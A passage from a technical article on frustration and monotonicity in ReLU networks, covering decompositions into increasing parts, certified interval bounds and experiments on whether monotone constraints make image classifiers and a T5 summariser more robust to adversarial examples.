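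They compared each trained network with three kinds of control. For the first, they shuffled the weights within each layer but kept the convolutional structure. For the second, they shuffled the weights across layers, which destroyed that structure. For the third, they replaced the weights with random ones, like those of a network before training.

The trained networks had a frustration of about 0.4, and the networks with fresh weights about 0.5. The differences were small, but in all seven cases the trained network had the lowest value, followed by the network shuffled within layers and then the one shuffled across layers. The lower frustration therefore comes partly from the convolutional structure and partly from where training puts each weight.

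For about 500 images, Wendin and colleagues also computed the frustration of the active part of each network, leaving out neurons that output zero and every output score except the winning class's. It was nearly always lower than for the whole network. This fits the earlier finding that neurons can have clearer directions near a single input. But the active part also has fewer edges, and so fewer loops that can conflict. They compared it only with the whole network, not with the active parts of shuffled networks.

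A frustration of 0.4 is much closer to the ceiling of 0.5 than to balance, and Wendin and colleagues themselves describe the networks as "rather far from structural balance". To see what it means for a path, suppose that each edge fails to fit with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A path has the sign we expect if it contains an even number of such edges. For a path of $L$ edges, the probability of this is

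$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.2^L\right),$$

which is 0.6 for one edge, 0.52 for two and 0.504 for three. For eight edges, it differs from one half by about one in a million. Such a network would have paths of both signs from practically every pixel, so the labelling pass would call them all mixed.

### Near-monotonicity and the search for adversarial examples

Even a slight tendency can matter when it adds up over many pixels and paths, so Wendin and colleagues tested the signs directly. They took 1,000 images and changed every pixel value by a random amount in the direction of its sign, 100 times per image. Each time, they recorded $\Omega$, the share of the network's 1,000 class scores that moved in the direction predicted from their own signs.

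An $\Omega$ near 0 shows as much order as one near 1, because nearly all the scores moved the opposite way. When a network has paths of both signs, which sign will have the larger effect can't be predicted from its frustration. Wendin and colleagues therefore summarise the results with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5, chosen so that $\Omega$ differs from one half by at least $\lambda$ in a fraction $2\lambda$ of the trials.

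For the trained networks, $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.25. At $\lambda = 0.25$, at least three quarters of the scores move together, either in the predicted direction or in the opposite one, in half of the trials. At $\lambda = 0.1$, at least 60% move together in a fifth of the trials. $\lambda$ was almost never above 0.05 in the controls, which were networks with fresh random weights and trained networks with random directions.

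For most images, the scores either matched the prediction at every size of change or reversed it at every size. But in four of the seven networks, the scores matched it for some images and reversed it for others. An attack based on these signs would therefore have to try both the preferred direction and its opposite, which takes only two forward passes.

But the preferred direction doesn't look like a good direction for an attack. About 90% of the images kept their class after a change of length 4 in that direction. Wendin and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks are robust there. They don't give the same figure for random directions, which also rarely change a network's decision, so we can't tell whether the preferred direction is unusually safe.

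The result is also only an indirect test of inc and dec labels. The same signs are used for all 1,000 scores, while an attack needs one score to overtake another. If the scores of the current class and its rival both rise by 3, the margin between them doesn't change. A more direct test would choose rivals whose scores are predicted to move in the opposite direction from the current class's score, then measure the margin. One could also compute the signs separately for each margin, so that they don't have to be a compromise across hundreds of irrelevant scores.

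### Splitting a trained network into two increasing parts

Any trained ReLU network can be written as the difference of two networks without negative weights, however high its frustration. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, use this to explain image classifiers. Their method relies on the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b.$$

Each neuron gets two values, whose difference is its original value. Positive weights pass each value to the same half of the network, and negative weights pass it to the other half. Neither half subtracts anything, so both are increasing and convex.

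The drawback is that the two values can become enormous. In an ordinary neuron, positive and negative terms largely cancel, but here they accumulate separately. Take a network with two neurons per layer, both computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(3v_1 - 2v_2)$ from the two neurons before them. If both start from the same non-negative input $x$, every neuron in every layer has the value $x$. The two halves grow about fivefold per layer:

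| Layer | First half | Second half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3x$ | $2x$ | $x$ |
| 2 | $13x$ | $12x$ | $x$ |
| 3 | $63x$ | $62x$ | $x$ |

In VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, Zimmermann and Loho found values of around $10^{18}$ in the late layers. Rounding errors reached about $10^9$, even in high-precision arithmetic. To avoid this, they rescale the values or shift both halves by the same amount, which leaves their difference unchanged.

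Shifting fixes the arithmetic but wouldn't make the split useful for proving safety. To bound the output for $x$ between 0 and 1, we would evaluate the first half at 1 and the second at 0. After three layers, this gives an upper bound of 63, but the true maximum is 1. Shifting both halves doesn't change this bound, because the bound depends on how much each half rises over the interval.

The gradients of the two halves become just as large, so Zimmermann and Loho subtract a correction from them too. A setting $\alpha$ controls the size of the correction. At $\alpha = 0$ they use the gradients of the split network, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ they get a multiple of the original network's gradient. They use the results to draw saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the decision.

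Their best maps use values between these extremes. On VGG16, they checked whether the most strongly marked pixel lay on the object. With one of their methods, which uses only gradients, it did for 90% of images at $\alpha = 0.5$, 96% at $\alpha = 0.35$ and 40% at $\alpha = 0$, compared with 46% for random maps. For this method, the split therefore improved on the original gradient, but the uncorrected gradients of the increasing parts were no better than chance. Zimmermann and Loho didn't use the split to search for adversarial examples.

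### Training the difference directly

The two halves need not become so large if a network is built as a difference from the start. Fingerhut and colleagues train two networks without negative weights, $\Phi_+$ and $\Phi_-$, and subtract the second from the first. This gives a decomposition function without any splitting, so two forward passes are enough to bound the output over a box. If $l$ and $u$ are its lower and upper corners, the output lies between

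$$\Phi_+(l) - \Phi_-(u) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi_+(u) - \Phi_-(l).$$

The training loss includes the gap between these bounds, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, so the network learns to predict accurately and to keep its bounds close together.

The total variation of the function limits how small this gap can be. For a function of several inputs, we move from the lower corner of the box to the upper one without lowering any input, and add up all the rises and falls of the output. The total variation is the largest sum any such route produces.

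The limit holds because neither $\Phi_+$ nor $\Phi_-$ can fall on any step of the route, so each step changes the output by at most the sum of their rises. Over the whole route, these rises add up to at most the gap between the bounds. Fingerhut and colleagues also show that some pair of increasing functions always reaches this limit, though a network of a given size may be unable to represent that pair.

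The limit also determines how good the upper bound can be. If we add the two bounds together, the result is always $f(l) + f(u)$, whichever difference we use to write the function $f$. The upper bound is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(l) + f(u) + \text{gap}\big).$$

In the running example, the best difference makes this bound equal to the true maximum, because the margin changes direction only once as $x_3$ rises. A function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 ten times has a total variation of 20, so its best possible upper bound is 10, although the function never exceeds 1. Training can bring the bounds close to the best possible ones, but they will be close to the true range only if the trained function also changes direction only a few times inside the box.

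Fingerhut and colleagues tested their networks on tasks including a wavy curve with six turning points and a model of two connected water tanks. In the table below, an accuracy of 1 means perfect prediction. The ratio compares the gap with the range of outputs they found by sampling, so 1 is ideal.

| Weight $\beta$ | Accuracy, curve | Ratio, curve | Accuracy, tanks | Ratio, tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
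| 0 | 0.9846 | 1.821 | 0.9999 | 1.883 |
| 0.01 | 0.9857 | 1.024 | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.9883 | 1.004 | 0.9985 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.9392 | 1.000 | 0.8646 | 1.000 |

With $\beta = 0.05$, the gap was within 0.5% of the limit on both tasks, with little or no loss of accuracy. Raising $\beta$ to 1 could hardly bring the bounds any closer to the range of outputs, so it only flattened the function and made its predictions worse.

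These tasks suit the method. Over a short interval, the curve usually only rises or only falls. The tanks are monotone because, at a constant inflow, starting with more water never leads to less water later. Image classifiers have many more inputs and may change direction far more often, and Fingerhut and colleagues tested only the prediction of numerical values. The method would extend to classifiers in principle, because the difference between two class scores is also a difference of two increasing functions.

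Deeper networks also had much lower ratios. On the wavy curve without the penalty, the average ratio was 3.58 with two layers and 1.05 with eight. On the eight-layer networks, CROWN's ratio was 1.26, and computing its bounds took 256 times as long. The optimised version, α-CROWN, reached 1.002 but took about 20,600 times as long. Interval bound propagation gives the same bounds as the two forward passes, so the contribution is a network on which simple bounds work well, rather than a better way of computing bounds.

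These bounds can prove that a box contains no adversarial example, but they don't locate one. The upper bound evaluates $\Phi_+$ at one corner and $\Phi_-$ at the opposite corner, and no single input can be at both.

### Easy to find, but not necessarily less harmful

If the margin is monotone in every input, its highest value is at a known corner. Monotonicity therefore helps an attacker as much as a verifier, and it doesn't limit how high the margin is at that corner. Logistic regression is fully monotone, yet a single gradient step made Goodfellow and colleagues' model misclassify nearly every image. Only experiments can show whether monotone networks are less vulnerable.

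Zimmermann and Loho trained classifiers for handwritten digits with no negative weights, so that brightening a pixel never lowers any of the ten scores. Their fully connected version had a median accuracy of 98.30%, compared with 98.39% for the same design without the restriction. For a convolutional design, the figures were 98.50% and 99.19%. Networks with monotone scores can therefore be highly accurate on this task, but an attacker can't tell from this monotonicity which way to change a pixel. A brighter pixel can raise both the rival's score and the current class's, just as $x_3$ raises both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the running example.

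In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Liu and colleagues made a different part of the network monotone. Their networks distinguish two digits, such as 2 and 7. Convolutional layers reduce the image to two feature neurons, and another hidden layer turns these into class probabilities. Raising the first feature must favour the first digit, and raising the second must favour the other. Liu and colleagues penalise slopes of the wrong sign during training and increase the penalty until a solver proves that none remain.

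The labelling pass would miss much of this monotonicity. In four networks that Liu and colleagues trained this way on various tasks, between 28% and 43% of the paths from the monotone features to the output were negative, but the solver certified the networks as monotone.

Liu and colleagues attacked the digit classifiers with 30 steps of projected gradient descent. Networks with and without the monotonicity constraint were about equally accurate on unaltered images, but the monotone ones were more accurate on attacked images at the attack strengths they tried. This is encouraging, but the pixels still reach the two features through ordinary convolutional layers, so the worst image remains hard to find, and the attack may have missed more adversarial examples on the monotone networks. An exact method like that of Tjeng and colleagues could check this on small enough networks.

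A more recent experiment raises the same difficulty for language models. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, modified T5-small, a text model with about 60 million parameters. A transformer such as T5 alternates between attention, which combines information from different words, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Cooper and colleagues constrained only the feed-forward layers, which update a position's values $h$ by

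$$F(h) = h + A^{\dagger} g(Ah).$$

Here $A$ converts the values into a chosen set of coordinates, $g$ is a network without negative weights, and $A^{\dagger}$ converts the result back. Within that layer, raising an input coordinate can't lower any output coordinate. Attention can still reverse the effect, so the model as a whole isn't monotone and its inputs have no labels.

They fine-tuned this model and an unconstrained version to summarise text, then attacked both with HotFlip. HotFlip uses gradients to choose which five words or word fragments in the input to replace, and what to replace them with. They attacked 100 news articles and counted an attack as a success if it raised the model's loss by more than 10%.

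| Model | Successful attacks | Average rise in loss | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 69% | 0.42 | 21.3% |
| Fine-tuned, unconstrained | 63% | 0.35 | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned, monotone layers | 19% | 0.14 | 5.2% |

The monotone model started with a higher loss, which makes any given rise smaller in relative terms. But its absolute rise was also 60% smaller than the unconstrained model's, so the higher starting loss explains only a small part of the difference. The constraint made the summaries slightly worse. Their score on a standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries fell from 25.0 to 24.2.

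Cooper and colleagues suggest that the constraint weakens the gradients. If a hidden unit's activation function levels off for large values, its slope there is close to zero, and without negative weights, raising the coordinates further can't bring the unit back into its steeper range. HotFlip then has less information for choosing replacements. This would explain why the attack fails more often, but harmful replacements could still exist.

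Their second attack searched for a short sequence of words that would disrupt the model on every article when added to the start, trying candidate words one position at a time. The loss rose by 0.73% for the monotone model and 0.89% for the unconstrained one, so the attack barely worked on either and can't settle the matter. A stronger test would search for five harmful replacements per article without using gradients. If that search succeeded equally often on both models, the constraint would only have made harmful inputs harder for HotFlip to find.
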